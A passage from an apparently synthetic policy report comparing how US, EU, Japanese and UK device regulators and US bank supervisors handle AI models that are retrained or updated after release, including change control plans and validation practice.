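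The cost of FDA review does not readily explain why a device maker would forgo a change plan, since a plan that replaces several expensive submissions should be attractive. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Response HHS Health Sector AI RFI* (2026) describes review as costly and slow, and notes that some makers have abandoned promising tools because of it. Others avoid medical claims so that their products fall outside the FDA's authority. For change plans, the deterrent would have to be the extra work of writing the plan and defending it during the first review, when the maker may be short of money and doesn't yet know whether the product will sell.

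A plan is therefore worthwhile only if the maker expects to make enough changes that would otherwise need review. If a plan takes as much work as one later submission, a maker that retrains its model every year would make up for that work with the first update, while one that never retrains would have wasted it. The radiology review gives a rough indication of how often makers return to the FDA. Its 1,080 submissions covered 870 different devices, so 210 were repeats, and at least 660 devices (76%) appeared only once. Many of those devices are too new to have needed a second submission, but the figure suggests that frequent returns are not typical.

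Some makers may be updating their products without returning to the FDA, because the changes fall below the threshold for a submission. They record these changes in their own files, where outsiders can't count them. A maker that does need clearance may be able to use a Special 510(k), a shorter route for certain changes to its own device. Twenty of the 159 AI devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k)s in 2024 took that route. If small changes and short reviews are enough for most makers, low use of change plans is weak evidence that the rules have kept them from changing their products. It would be much stronger evidence if most of the 660 devices had not changed at all, but public records don't show which is the case.

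The Bipartisan Policy Center also points out that plans can't cover some changes, so makers still have limited ability to update their models or expand their indications without a new submission. This would deter a company that mainly wants its device to detect more diseases from seeking a plan, but it doesn't explain why so few makers have plans for simple retraining.

For retraining, labelled data may be the tighter constraint. The radiologists' society RSNA told the FDA that companies have uneven access to real patients' data for training and validating their models. Even the maker of an established product can have too little data. MIM tested its brain model on scans from a single institution, and for 9 of the 17 structures it had too few cases to show equivalence on overlap. When MIM redraws outlines for a test set, a dosimetrist (a specialist in planning radiation doses) draws them,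 then a team of dosimetrists reviews them, followed by a radiation oncologist. A maker that can't do this work for each update gains little from permission to update.

The maker also needs a reason to spend the money. Discoveries in Health Policy (2025), a policy blog, argues that where insurers do not pay separately for AI, the fee for reading a scan effectively caps the AI's price, often at a few dollars per examination. A hypothetical maker that charges $3 an examination and spends $300,000 on new labels and testing would need 100,000 additional examinations to recover the money. A modest gain in accuracy may therefore not pay for itself unless customers would otherwise leave.

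The evidence on data and prices makes both explanations plausible but doesn't show how many makers they affect. Dabek and colleagues counted plans, so their results don't explain why a company decided against one. Interviews with makers that considered a plan and dropped it would help, as would figures on how many plans the FDA turned down or makers withdrew during review.

### The petition on computer-aided detection

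Some makers want much more freedom than a plan provides. In October 2025 Harrison.ai, which makes radiology AI, petitioned the FDA to exempt software that detects, diagnoses or triages disease on medical images from some 510(k) requirements. A company with a 510(k) for one such device could have released others of the same type without a new submission. In return, it would have had to monitor them after release, publish information about them and train users.

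The FDA received more than 45 comments, and Carey reports that most opposed the idea. RSNA objected that the exemption would cover more than small changes. It would have allowed entirely new products, including ones with new architectures and data sources, to reach patients without FDA review. Discoveries in Health Policy, which was more sympathetic, noted that the exemption would favour companies that already had clearances.

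The FDA refused the petition on April 1, 2026, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review. The agency argued that success with one device does not show that a company can develop the next one properly, because each medical task needs its own expertise, representative data and way of establishing the right answer. The petition would also have let makers judge whether their own monitoring was adequate, with no way for the FDA to evaluate it.

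Harrison.ai had argued that radiologists would readily notice if a program became less safe or effective. The FDA replied that the patient's true condition is often unknown when the radiologist reads the scan. If a program marks a suspicious area on a mammogram, for example, the doctor may need a biopsy to find out whether it is a false alarm. This is a strong objection to relying on radiologists instead of testing the program before release.

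The FDA and Harrison.ai drew opposite conclusions from the same statistic. Over several years, the FDA had put every 510(k) for one type of computer-aided detection or diagnosis device on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or their results. Many of the applicants already had a similar device on the market, so the FDA concluded that even experienced companies make mistakes. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai answered that a 100% failure rate suggests something is wrong with the FDA's demands. The statistic can't settle who is right. It would help to know how many of these makers had to change their device and how many only had to supply more evidence for it.

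The FDA suggested that makers use change plans to achieve some of what the petition sought. Harrison.ai replied that plans "do not address the core problem", which is largely true for its own products. The company has 9 FDA clearances covering 13 indications for chest X-rays and brain CT scans, and wants to offer American hospitals a program that checks for more than 100 findings at once. A plan could let the company retrain the program on findings the FDA has authorised. Adding other findings would normally change the indications, which a plan generally can't do.

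MIM can add whole organs under its plan because its indications already cover outlining structures in many parts of the body. A detection program's authorisation is tied more closely to particular diseases because its errors are harder to spot. A radiotherapy planner can see a badly drawn bladder and correct it, but a radiologist who trusts a detection program may not notice a tumour it missed.

Harrison.ai now favours making evidence cheaper to produce over seeking an exemption. The FDA often wants a study in which several radiologists read the same set of cases, but the company would rather test the program alone. It also wants the FDA to accept more data from abroad, where its software is already in use. Foreign data could shorten the wait for products with a long record elsewhere, if the patients and scanners are similar. Testing the program alone would save money, but it wouldn't show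 whether radiologists make better decisions with its help.

Harrison.ai also raises the problem of makers that remove findings or narrow a product's uses after hearing from FDA reviewers. The FDA tracks refusals and withdrawn applications, but it doesn't systematically track these changes. The company has a commercial interest in calling them a loss, and concedes that they may sometimes be appropriate. Counting the removed findings, with the evidence for each, would be one of the most direct ways to test whether the rules make devices less capable. Scott Gottlieb, the former FDA commissioner, has made a similar claim about medical records software, writing that many developers "intentionally limited their software's features" to avoid costly and uncertain regulation, according to Healthcare Dive.

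### Models built in hospitals

Gottlieb has also proposed that Congress create separate rules for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. The rules would neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Three experts who spoke to the publication supported the idea.

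The law is currently unclear enough to make new rules attractive. According to Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety, Ethics*, many academic centres are building their own models, and most regard them as exempt from FDA oversight because they don't sell them across state lines. A centre that disagreed might have to treat each significant retraining as a change to a medical device. Hospitals also have an advantage over outside companies because they hold recent records of their own patients and eventually learn their outcomes. The hospital in Perth, for instance, could have kept its bed forecasts accurate by retraining every month.

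The main argument against lighter rules is that a hospital may have the records but not use them well. Mello (2025), in testimony to Congress, said that most healthcare organisations do not properly test AI before using it on patients. Some monitor a tool only by checking that it is switched on and working. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of research on AI in hospitals, found that the capacity to oversee AI is concentrated in a few well-resourced institutions. Gottlieb's proposal is limited to academic centres, which are more likely to be among them, but an academic centre may still lack a team that can detect drift or a bad update.

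A hospital that builds, tests and uses its own model also has a conflict of interest. It has no outside customer to question the results, and its researchers may be reluctant to withdraw their own work. Independent reviewers within the hospital who have the power to stop a release could reduce that risk, especially if an outside inspector could examine their records. A framework would also have to settle what happens when a centre shares its model with a smaller hospital, which may have different patients and nobody qualified to check how well the model works on them.

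## Rules on device changes in Europe and elsewhere

When an update to medical AI needs approval in the European Union, the company seeks it from a notified body, the private assessor that certified the device, rather than from a government agency. Two laws determine which updates need approval. The Medical Device Regulation covers every medical device. The AI Act adds rules for high-risk AI systems, which will include most medical AI, but those rules don't apply to devices until 2028.

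### Significant changes under the Medical Device Regulation

An update to an AI device may count as a significant change under the Medical Device Regulation (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026, *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*). Such a change can trigger a new conformity assessment, in which the maker shows that the device meets the legal requirements.

Notified bodies review changes more closely for devices in higher risk classes. For the riskiest devices, the notified body has examined the full technical file, and the maker needs its approval for any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. The notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the existing certificate. For most diagnostic software, which falls in the middle classes, the notified body certifies the maker's quality system and examines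 a sample of its technical files. The maker must tell the notified body about substantial changes to that system or to the range of devices it covers.

The Regulation has no formal equivalent of the US change plan. A maker can discuss future retraining with its notified body, but has no statutory right to make the change later based on an agreed test.

### Pre-determined changes under the AI Act

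The AI Act has its own term and test for changes. A system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which Article 3(23) defines as a change after release that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. The current wording is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.

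Article 43(4) exempts certain changes to high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance "shall not constitute a substantial modification" if the maker determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. According to Carvalho and colleagues, that description should include the technical means of keeping the system compliant as it changes.

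The definition and the exemption overlap. Suppose the maker of the program that checks X-rays for misplaced tubes plans from the start to retrain it every six months. Article 43(4) might not cover the retraining, because the program is a locked algorithm between releases and so arguably does not "continue to learn". The retraining would still fall outside the definition of a substantial modification, because the maker foresaw it. The non-binding summary in the European Commission's *Article 43*, a web page that also gives the text, has the same ambiguity. It describes the exemption once as covering systems that continue to learn and once as covering any change that the maker has predetermined and documented.

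Article 43(4) is more explicit than US law about programs that adjust themselves in the hospital. The FDA considers such devices case by case. But Article 43(4) still requires the maker to determine the changes in performance beforehand, and a self-adjusting model's next version depends on data that nobody has seen yet. One solution would be for the maker to set limits, such as letting the program move its alarm threshold within a tested range and requiring it to return to the previous version if sensitivity falls below 88%.

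The exemption also covers only changes that the maker determined "at the moment of the initial conformity assessment". Read literally, this excludes a list that the maker draws up a year later. A notified body might accept such a list as part of a new assessment, but the text leaves this unclear. In the United States, a maker can propose a plan for a device already on the market by including it in a later submission.

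Carvalho and colleagues complain that the Act is unclear about what counts as substantial. MedTech Europe, the device industry's trade association, raised a similar concern in November 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper. The Act does define the term, but it is hard to say when a change affects compliance. Suppose an unplanned retraining raises the X-ray program's sensitivity from 90% to 93% and lowers its specificity from 90% to 88%. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy without giving a number, so the maker could argue that the program still complies. A cautious notified body could reply that the balance of errors has changed and someone should check whether it is still appropriate.

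The US threshold for a new 510(k) is no more precise, but the FDA has published guidance with worked examples. Carvalho and colleagues note that Article 96 of the AI Act calls on the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification.

### Accuracy and feedback loops

The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them to perform consistently throughout their lives and to declare their accuracy in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. If a system continues to learn after release, its possibly biased outputs may influence its later inputs. Makers must eliminate these feedback loops, or reduce them "as far as possible", and take measures against any that remain.

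This duty addresses only part of the problem of models that learn from data they have altered. In the earlier sepsis example, the alarms that altered the records were accurate, so a maker might not recognise them as biased output. The duty also covers only systems that continue to learn, although a locked model that is retrained every year can have the same feedback loop. Its maker must still meet the Act's general accuracy requirements, but the specific duty may not apply. Article 15 doesn't prescribe a remedy, so each maker has to choose one and defend it to its notified body.

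### When the AI Act will apply to devices

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026. It postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements now apply to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2028. The previous date was August 2, 2027, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. MedTech Europe had asked for August 2029. Article 43(4) has therefore had no practical effect on medical devices so far.

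The Omnibus also exempts older products. If a maker lawfully sells at least one copy of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements. A significant design change after the deadline ends the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030 in any case, which might affect sales to some state hospitals.

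This gives makers a direct reason to leave an older model unchanged. If two similar X-ray programs reach the market in July 2028, the maker of one can keep selling it under device law alone as long as it never changes the program, but if the other maker makes a significant change in 2029 to correct for drift, it must meet the AI Act's requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy before selling the improved version. The incentive will be weaker for companies that also launch new products, since they will have to build systems for complying with the Act anyway.

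The law firm Cobalt points out that the Omnibus doesn't explain how large a change must be to end the exemption. A recital in the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. That helps only a little, because a device certified before the Act applied has never had an AI Act assessment in which its maker could have listed future changes. It therefore remains uncertain whether retraining the maker had already planned would end the exemption.

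By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify where device makers can skip particular AI Act duties because device law already gives equal protection. It can limit only the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so it can't use this power to remove the Article 43 rule on reassessment after a substantial modification. It could still narrow that rule indirectly by limiting those duties, because a change is substantial only if it affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the intended purpose.

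Makers of adaptive devices may also have trouble finding an assessor. The Omnibus lists categories that notified bodies must use when they apply to assess AI systems, and one is for systems that learn from their environment. A notified body that doesn't apply for this category may be unable to certify a continuously learning device, even if it already certifies locked ones.

The Act also limits a notified body's certificate for AI in regulated products to at most five years, and the maker needs a reassessment to extend it even if the model has not changed. A US clearance generally has no expiry date. Reassessment could reveal drift in an unchanged model, provided that the notified body asks for recent data instead of accepting the original test results again.

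### The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding predetermined change control plans to the Medical Device Regulation. Freyer and colleagues describe the proposed plans as much like the American ones, and say a maker would submit its plan with the application for the device. The provision would go into Annex IX, which governs assessments by notified bodies.

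From August 2028, the EU's AI Act will exempt a retraining from a new assessment if the maker planned it at the first assessment. The same retraining could still be a significant change under EU device law, and the notified body would then have to review it. If both laws recognised the same plan, the maker could make the change after passing the agreed tests.

The proposal had not become law by August 26, 2026, when the account by Freyer and colleagues ends. The European Parliament's public health committee had a draft report with amendments, and the Parliament and the Council still had to agree on a text. Freyer and colleagues expected adoption in 2027 or 2028.

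The Commission had also wanted to move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where the duties for high-risk systems would not apply to them directly. Legislators chose a different approach in the Omnibus, but Freyer and colleagues write that later revisions could still make the move. Article 43(4) would then no longer govern changes to medical devices, and the plan in device law would matter much more.

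Freyer and colleagues consider change plans a positive step, but they share the main objection to the American plans, which is that makers of innovative AI often can't foresee the changes they will need. They also argue that, under current rules, the cost and paperwork of a new assessment often lead makers to sell devices with a static model.

They offer no data or citation for the claim about static models. Their article is a commentary based on professional experience, and its authors include an employee of Philips, a medical device maker, and a lawyer in private practice. They do cite surveys and reports in which manufacturers describe cancelled launches, delays and products withdrawn from the EU. That evidence concerns the burden of device law in general, so it doesn't show how often a company held back a better model that was ready.

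The low use of change plans in the United States also suggests that there are other causes. Costly labels, low prices or a lack of demand could keep models static in Europe as well. Comparing the release dates of the same product's versions in Europe and the United States would be a better test. Freyer and colleagues recommend that the EU's device database link each product to its software versions and post-release changes, which would make this comparison much easier.

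Other parts of the proposal would affect who reviews an update. Medical software would start in Class I, the lowest risk class, where makers generally certify devices themselves. But Freyer and colleagues expect that the proposed criteria would still put most software in a higher class.

The proposal would give hospitals more freedom to build and share their own models. At present, a hospital can use a device it has made without a conformity assessment if no equivalent product is on the market and the hospital does not transfer the device to another institution. The proposal would allow transfers for reasons of public or patient health, and let a hospital keep its device for ten years after a commercial equivalent appeared. A hospital could then retrain a model for local patients without going to a notified body. Freyer and colleagues warn that a company might avoid its own assessment by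 supplying software through hospitals.

The proposal would also create regulatory sandboxes, where makers could test adaptive algorithms for a limited time under an authority's supervision. Regulators could see how a continuously learning device behaves with real patients, but testing in a sandbox would not authorise general sale.

### Five principles and an international document

Regulators elsewhere have mostly adopted the American idea of a change plan. In 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published five joint principles for such plans in devices that use machine learning. The MHRA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* says the principles are meant to keep the three countries aligned. MD+DI's *5 Guiding Principles for Predetermined Change Control Plans in MLMDs* reported that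 they expand on part of a 2021 document on good machine-learning practice, in particular its advice to monitor models after release.

The regulators wanted a plan to be focused and bounded, listing specific changes within the device's original purpose. It should be risk-based, with the maker managing the risks of each change from design to release, and evidence-based, with data showing that the benefits still outweigh the risks. It should also be transparent to users. The maker should take a "total product lifecycle" perspective, using new data and users' experience for as long as the device is on the market.

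On August 6, 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published the final version of *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. It has the same five principles but applies them to all medical device software, with or without AI.

IMDRF divides a plan into a description of changes, a change plan and an impact assessment. These closely match the parts of an American plan, although IMDRF uses "change plan" for only the middle part, which covers testing and release. IMDRF wants pass marks that are "quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk, and clinically meaningful", and a mechanism to stop any change that fails.

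The FDA also asks the maker to explain separately how it will manage data and how it will retrain the model. The IMDRF document treats data as part of testing and has no section on retraining, probably because it also covers software without a trained model. A maker that followed only the IMDRF outline could leave out details that an FDA reviewer would want.

IMDRF leaves the most contentious decisions to national regulators. It does not define which changes a plan may include and acknowledges that some countries may not accept plans at all. Countries also differ on when a change needs authorisation, so a retraining that needs a plan in one market may need no review in another. Some may let a maker make minor revisions to its plan without approval, while others may forbid versions tailored to a single hospital or patient. Review times can also differ.

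The document describes faster updates, better care and less paperwork as benefits of plans, but doesn't measure them. It also describes drawbacks. Preparing a plan takes time, can delay a product's launch and gives the regulator more to review. To avoid the delay, IMDRF suggests leaving the plan out of the first application and submitting it with the first change. This could help a small company that can't yet take on the extra work, but a plan submitted that late might not count under the literal wording of the EU's Article 43(4).

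### Japan's confirmation scheme

Japan had a legal route for planned changes more than two years before the US Congress created one. A revision of its law on medicines and devices took effect in September 2020 and introduced IDATEN (Improvement Design within Approval for Timely Evaluation and Notice), which covers devices in general, including AI.

In Japan, a company normally has to apply for approval of a partial change before making a significant change to an approved device. Under IDATEN, it can first submit a plan that describes the change and how it will test the result. The Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency reviews the plan and the health minister confirms it. The company then notifies the authorities before making the change, instead of applying for approval. The minister then has a limited time to order the company to stop if the change departs from the confirmed plan.

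An American maker with an authorised plan may release the update without telling the FDA first. A Japanese maker has to wait through a notice period, but the authorities learn of each planned change before it reaches patients. The notifications also give the authorities a dated record of updates, which would help an investigator work out when a device's behaviour changed. A notification still involves much less scrutiny than a full review, and it would be a weak safeguard if the confirmed plan contained a poor test.

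### The position in the United Kingdom

The UK helped to write the 2023 principles but was slower to put them into law. In 2025 Great Britain still regulated devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives and do not provide for change plans. Makers of all but the lowest-risk devices use an approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body, which may have to review significant changes. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

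The MHRA set out its plans for software in a 2022 roadmap. It named its work on adaptive algorithms Project Ship of Theseus, after the ancient puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship after its owners replace every plank. The name fits because a series of small updates can replace most of the model that an assessor originally checked.

Britain also accepts many devices that carry the EU's CE mark. For these products, a notified body in the EU may in practice decide how quickly British hospitals receive an update. The reform of EU device law could therefore affect British patients even if British law stays the same.

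### One retraining under three systems

Suppose the maker of the X-ray program retrains it on recent films to catch more misplaced tubes. The scanners, inputs and purpose stay the same. To rule out a 2-point loss of sensitivity, the maker needs about 1,550 misplaced tubes under the assumptions used earlier, or about 15,500 films if 10% of tubes are misplaced. Hospitals that take 5,000 relevant films a month would supply them in just over three months.

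The same test could support an update in all three places, but the process after the test differs. The example assumes that the change is large enough to need review and that the program needs ministerial approval in Japan.

| Route | What the maker does after the test | Who decides on release | Likely further wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, no plan | Files a new 510(k) | FDA | About five months |
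| US, authorised plan | Records the results and updates the labelling | Maker, within the plan | Little or none |
| EU, current device law | Submits the significant change for assessment | Notified body | Depends on the depth of assessment |
| EU, proposed reform | Follows the plan in its certificate | Maker, within the plan | Probably little |
| Japan, no plan | Applies for approval of a partial change | Health ministry, after the agency's review | Probably months |
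| Japan, confirmed plan | Notifies the authorities in advance | Maker, unless the minister intervenes | A notice period, probably weeks |

The American figure for an update without a plan is the median 510(k) review time for AI devices in 2024. A simple retraining might be reviewed faster, particularly through a Special 510(k). On these assumptions, American hospitals would get the new version about eight months after the maker began collecting test films, or a little over three months with a plan. Even with a plan, collecting the test data would take months.

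In the EU, the maker will also have to consider the AI Act from August 2028. If the maker described this retraining at the first assessment, the change will not be a substantial modification under the Act. The notified body may still have to assess the change under device law unless the reform has passed by then. If the program was on the market before that date and has never had an assessment under the Act, the maker will have to work out whether retraining ends its exemption.

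A company that sells in the United States, Europe and Japan has to choose between releasing an update in each market as it is approved and waiting for the slowest approval. Staggered releases let some patients benefit sooner, but the company has to support several versions and keep their error reports separate. Waiting keeps every hospital on the same version, but American and Japanese patients have to use the older one until a European notified body finishes its review.

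If the maker found during retraining that adding the patient's age made the program more accurate, and none of its plans mentioned age, it would probably need a new 510(k) in the United States, a partial change approval in Japan and a review by its notified body in the EU. Meanwhile, it could release the retrained version without age wherever its plan allowed.

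## How US bank supervisors treat models that change

A US bank can generally release a retrained model without its supervisor's permission, so the bank's own checks on the change are important. For 15 years supervisors judged those checks against the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7. In April 2026 the agencies replaced it with a shorter document that gives banks more freedom. Neither document has a rule for models that retrain themselves, so banks have to decide how to apply a process designed for occasional changes to a model that changes every week.

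### A fraud model under the 2011 guidance

Suppose a bank builds a model that scores every card payment for fraud and holds the riskiest 0.5% until the customer confirms them. The bank processes 10 million payments a week, of which 10,000 are fraudulent. The model holds 50,000 payments and catches 7,000 of the frauds, or 70%.

The bank lists the model in an inventory of all its models. The Federal Reserve and OCC suggested recording each model's purpose, inputs, restrictions on use and latest update, and how long the bank expected it to remain valid. The developers then test the model's accuracy and stability, including with extreme inputs. For the fraud model, these might be a $50,000 purchase or a payment with no merchant code.

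Validation comes next. The validators should generally be people who did not build the model, do not use it, and have no stake in whether it passes. Developers can do some of the work if an independent person reviews it critically. If the validators find serious faults, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight limits. Monitoring begins once the bank approves the model and starts using it.

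The agencies expected a bank to review each model at least once a year, though the review could simply confirm that the earlier validation still held. A bank had to validate material changes in structure or technique, and any redeveloped model, before use. For adjustments and recalibration, it needed only an independent review and a preference for caution. The agencies didn't define "material", so a bank could argue that weekly retraining was a series of adjustments, while an examiner could call it redevelopment.

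Banks also had to compare an adjusted model with the original on real outcomes. If the new version did not do better, it probably needed more work before replacing the old one. This was stricter than the non-inferiority margins in device change plans, which allow the new version to be slightly worse. The comparison is easy for a fraud model, because both versions can score the same payments while only one determines which are held.

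The 2011 guidance did not encourage banks to freeze their models. The agencies warned that a credit model could lead to costly decisions if it was slow to reflect new lending standards. They also wrote that making a model's output more cautious was no excuse for not improving it.

### Where weekly retraining strains validation

Validation has three parts in both the 2011 and the 2026 guidance, and weekly retraining makes each of them harder.

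To assess conceptual soundness, validators examine whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense. They might check that a large purchase soon after a change of address raises the fraud score. If the model retrains itself, that relation could reverse in a version nobody has examined. If a review takes three working days, reviewing 52 versions a year takes 156 days, which is most of one validator's time. The validators could instead examine the retraining procedure once in depth and have software test each version by changing one input at a time and checking that the score moves in the expected direction.

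The second part, ongoing monitoring, depends on a stable point of comparison. If a fixed model starts holding 0.6% of payments instead of 0.5%, the payments must have changed. If the bank has just retrained the model, the new version could be the cause. The bank can check by running a frozen copy of the old version on the same payments. If that copy also holds more of them, the payments have changed.

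The 2011 guidance also covered changes to a model's computer code. Only approved people could alter it, and the bank had to log every change. Retraining usually changes a model's parameters but not its code. A bank could therefore follow this advice fully and still be unable to identify which version had blocked a customer's card, unless it also stored each week's parameters.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened. It includes back-testing, which uses data from a period not used to build the model. If a bank retrains its fraud model weekly and customers take eight weeks to report nearly all fraud, the bank will have retrained the model eight times before it has nearly complete results for one version. For a credit model that predicts default within a year, it will have retrained the model 52 times. The agencies recommended early-warning measures for models with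 long horizons but said these could not replace back-testing. For a loan, such a measure might be a missed first payment.

The delay also affects training. If customers report only 60% of fraud within a week, a model trained on last week's payments would learn from data that labels 4,000 of the 10,000 frauds as genuine purchases. Waiting eight weeks would correct most of these labels, but the training data would not include the latest kinds of fraud.

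Credit models benefit less from weekly retraining anyway. A lender that makes 20,000 loans a year, 4% of which default, learns of about 15 new defaults a week, which is too few to change a good model much.

### Effective challenge in practice

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Suppose the head of the card business likes a new version of the fraud model because it holds fewer payments and customers complain less, but a validator finds that the new version misses more fraud on small online purchases. The validator needs the skill to find this, pay that does not depend on approving models, and enough authority to stop the release. The agencies warned that users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. They suggested looking for a record of cases in which validation had changed a model or how the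 bank used it.

According to the OCC's 2021 handbook for examiners, when developers and validators report to the same person, a bank might settle such disputes by a management committee vote in which that person typically takes no part. The OCC also noted that developers and validators have such similar skills that they tend to consult each other informally, which can weaken the validators' independence.

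If software produces a new version of a model every Sunday night, validators don't have time to challenge each one. They have to raise objections beforehand, when the bank chooses the data and the pass marks, and they need the power to switch retraining off.

### The handbook's advice on automatic updates

In that handbook, the OCC came closest to addressing automatic updates. It defined machine learning as a method that "optimizes automatically through experience and with limited or no human intervention". It said a bank's policies could set the priority, scope and frequency of validation, including for AI models whose algorithms and parameters are "frequently updated as new data arrive". The OCC didn't say how often to validate these models or whether software could release a new version without a person's approval. The bank would decide, and examiners would consider whether its policy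 was adequate.

The OCC was more specific about records in its handbook, where it told examiners to check that the bank kept a version history for each model, with the reasons, tests and approvals for every change. It also described challenger models, alternatives that a bank runs alongside the main model and can use temporarily if the main one performs badly.

The handbook was inconsistent about revalidation. The 2011 guidance stated that material changes "should also be subject to validation". The handbook's version of that passage said such changes "likely warrant validation", but its advice on inventories still told banks to validate any materially changed model. A bank that saw revalidation as optional and an examiner who required it could each have cited the handbook. The OCC withdrew both the handbook and the 2011 guidance in April 2026.

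### The guidance of April 2026

The new guidance, dated April 17, 2026, is SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC.

| Matter | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | All banks, in proportion to their use of models | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Regular review | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Changed models | Validate material changes before use | Validation varies with the frequency and scope of changes, among other things |
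| Old and new versions | Compare both with real outcomes | Not mentioned |
| Use before validation | Possible if, for example, data are scarce, with extra controls | Possible if, for example, the business need is urgent, with extra controls |
| Theory that is hard to evaluate | Review the theory and compare alternatives | Interpretability measures or benchmarking may be more practical |
| Changes to code | Restrict and log them | Not mentioned |
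| Automatic retraining | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The guidance can also be relevant to banks below the $30 billion threshold that rely heavily on complex models. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Orrick, gives the earlier threshold as $1 billion, although the 2011 document itself had none.

The definition of a model is also narrower, now covering only "complex" quantitative methods and excluding fixed rules, such as one that blocks any card used in two countries within an hour. It still covers the fraud model in the example, but not generative or agentic AI. A bank can class a model as immaterial based on its purpose and how much business depends on it. The bank may then need only to identify the model, monitor it and watch for signs that it is becoming more important.

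Interpretability measures show which inputs drive a model's scores, and benchmarking compares the model with another one. Banks that use machine learning benefit when supervisors accept these checks, because nobody can derive a fraud model with thousands of decision trees from economic theory. Software can also repeat both checks for every new version of a model.

The Federal Reserve's text leaves open the main question about automatic updating, which is when an updated model needs new validation. It lists the "frequency and scope of model changes" among the factors that affect when and how a bank validates. A bank could equally conclude that a model that changes every week needs validation more often or that small weekly changes need only light checks. Validation generally comes before a model's "first use", but the agencies do not explain whether using a retrained version counts as a first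 use. They expect a bank to consider recalibrating or rebuilding a model that performs poorly, but do not say that the bank should validate the result. They also don't mention human approval of updates, version records or a way to restore the previous version.

The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering. Orrick notes that the statement had offered flexibility for rapid updates and that nothing specific has replaced it.

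The new guidance has less force than the old one had in practice, because the agencies promise not to criticise banks for departing from it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), a letter to the banks it supervises, says that non-compliance "alone" will bring no criticism, but the guidance itself doesn't include that word. The two versions probably have the same effect, since a footnote to the guidance still allows action against unsafe practices. An examiner can't fault a bank merely for dropping annual reviews, but could treat a lack of testing as an unsafe practice if an untested update locked 200,000 customers out of their accounts.

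Examiners can also cite the interagency safety and soundness standards, which are in federal regulations and which the agencies did not withdraw. The FDIC's *Model Risk Management Core Analysis Procedures* (2025), a module for its examiners, refers to these standards.

### Models whose code the bank cannot see

Many banks buy fraud and credit models from vendors that keep their code secret. In 2011 the agencies told banks to obtain evidence of how the product worked, its test results and its limitations. A bank then had to check the model against its own customers' outcomes. If the bank could not see the code, it could rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and observing the scores. The bank also needed a plan in case the vendor stopped supporting the product.

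The Federal Reserve's 2026 text keeps most of this. It acknowledges that a vendor may withhold code, data or methods, but still describes it as sound practice to understand the model's design, development data and performance. The bank should monitor the model and compare its predictions with real outcomes. If the bank customises the model, it should justify and evaluate its adjustments as part of validation. The text does not repeat the advice about losing a vendor.

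Neither document tells banks to get advance notice of each update. A bank can detect unannounced updates by sending the same 10,000 old payments to the vendor's model every night. If the model uses only the data in that file, a locked version will return identical scores, so any difference means the vendor has changed something. The bank can then test the new version on recent payments.

A contract that requires notice and lets the bank delay an update would be better, though a small bank may lack the bargaining power to get one. Delaying an update can also leave the bank more exposed to fraud, because a vendor that sees payments from hundreds of banks may have learned about a new scheme before it reaches this one.

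### Relief or a lost standard

Lawyers and bankers have mostly described the new guidance as a relief. The law firm Davis Polk writes that examiners long treated the 2011 guidance as binding, and that many people thought it too prescriptive yet unclear in important places. Orrick reports that the 2011 guidance led banks to spend heavily on fixed validation cycles, documentation and organisational structures. The head of the American Bankers Association called the changes "necessary, practical and actionable", according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026).

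The complaint has some official support. In 2025 the OCC had to tell community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year. The 2011 document had asked only for an annual review. Unnecessary validations can make updates less safe, because validators who are re-examining stable models have less time for the ones that have changed.

Others think that banks have lost a clear standard. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, argues that bankers must now resolve many concerns about AI themselves, especially about AI agents. For ordinary models that retrain, a validator who wanted to stop an untested update could once point to the agencies' own sentence on material changes, but now has to rely on the bank's policy, which the bank can rewrite.

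The dispute is partly about supervision in general. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap several recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. The senator warned that the policies could hinder the oversight needed as AI increases risks.

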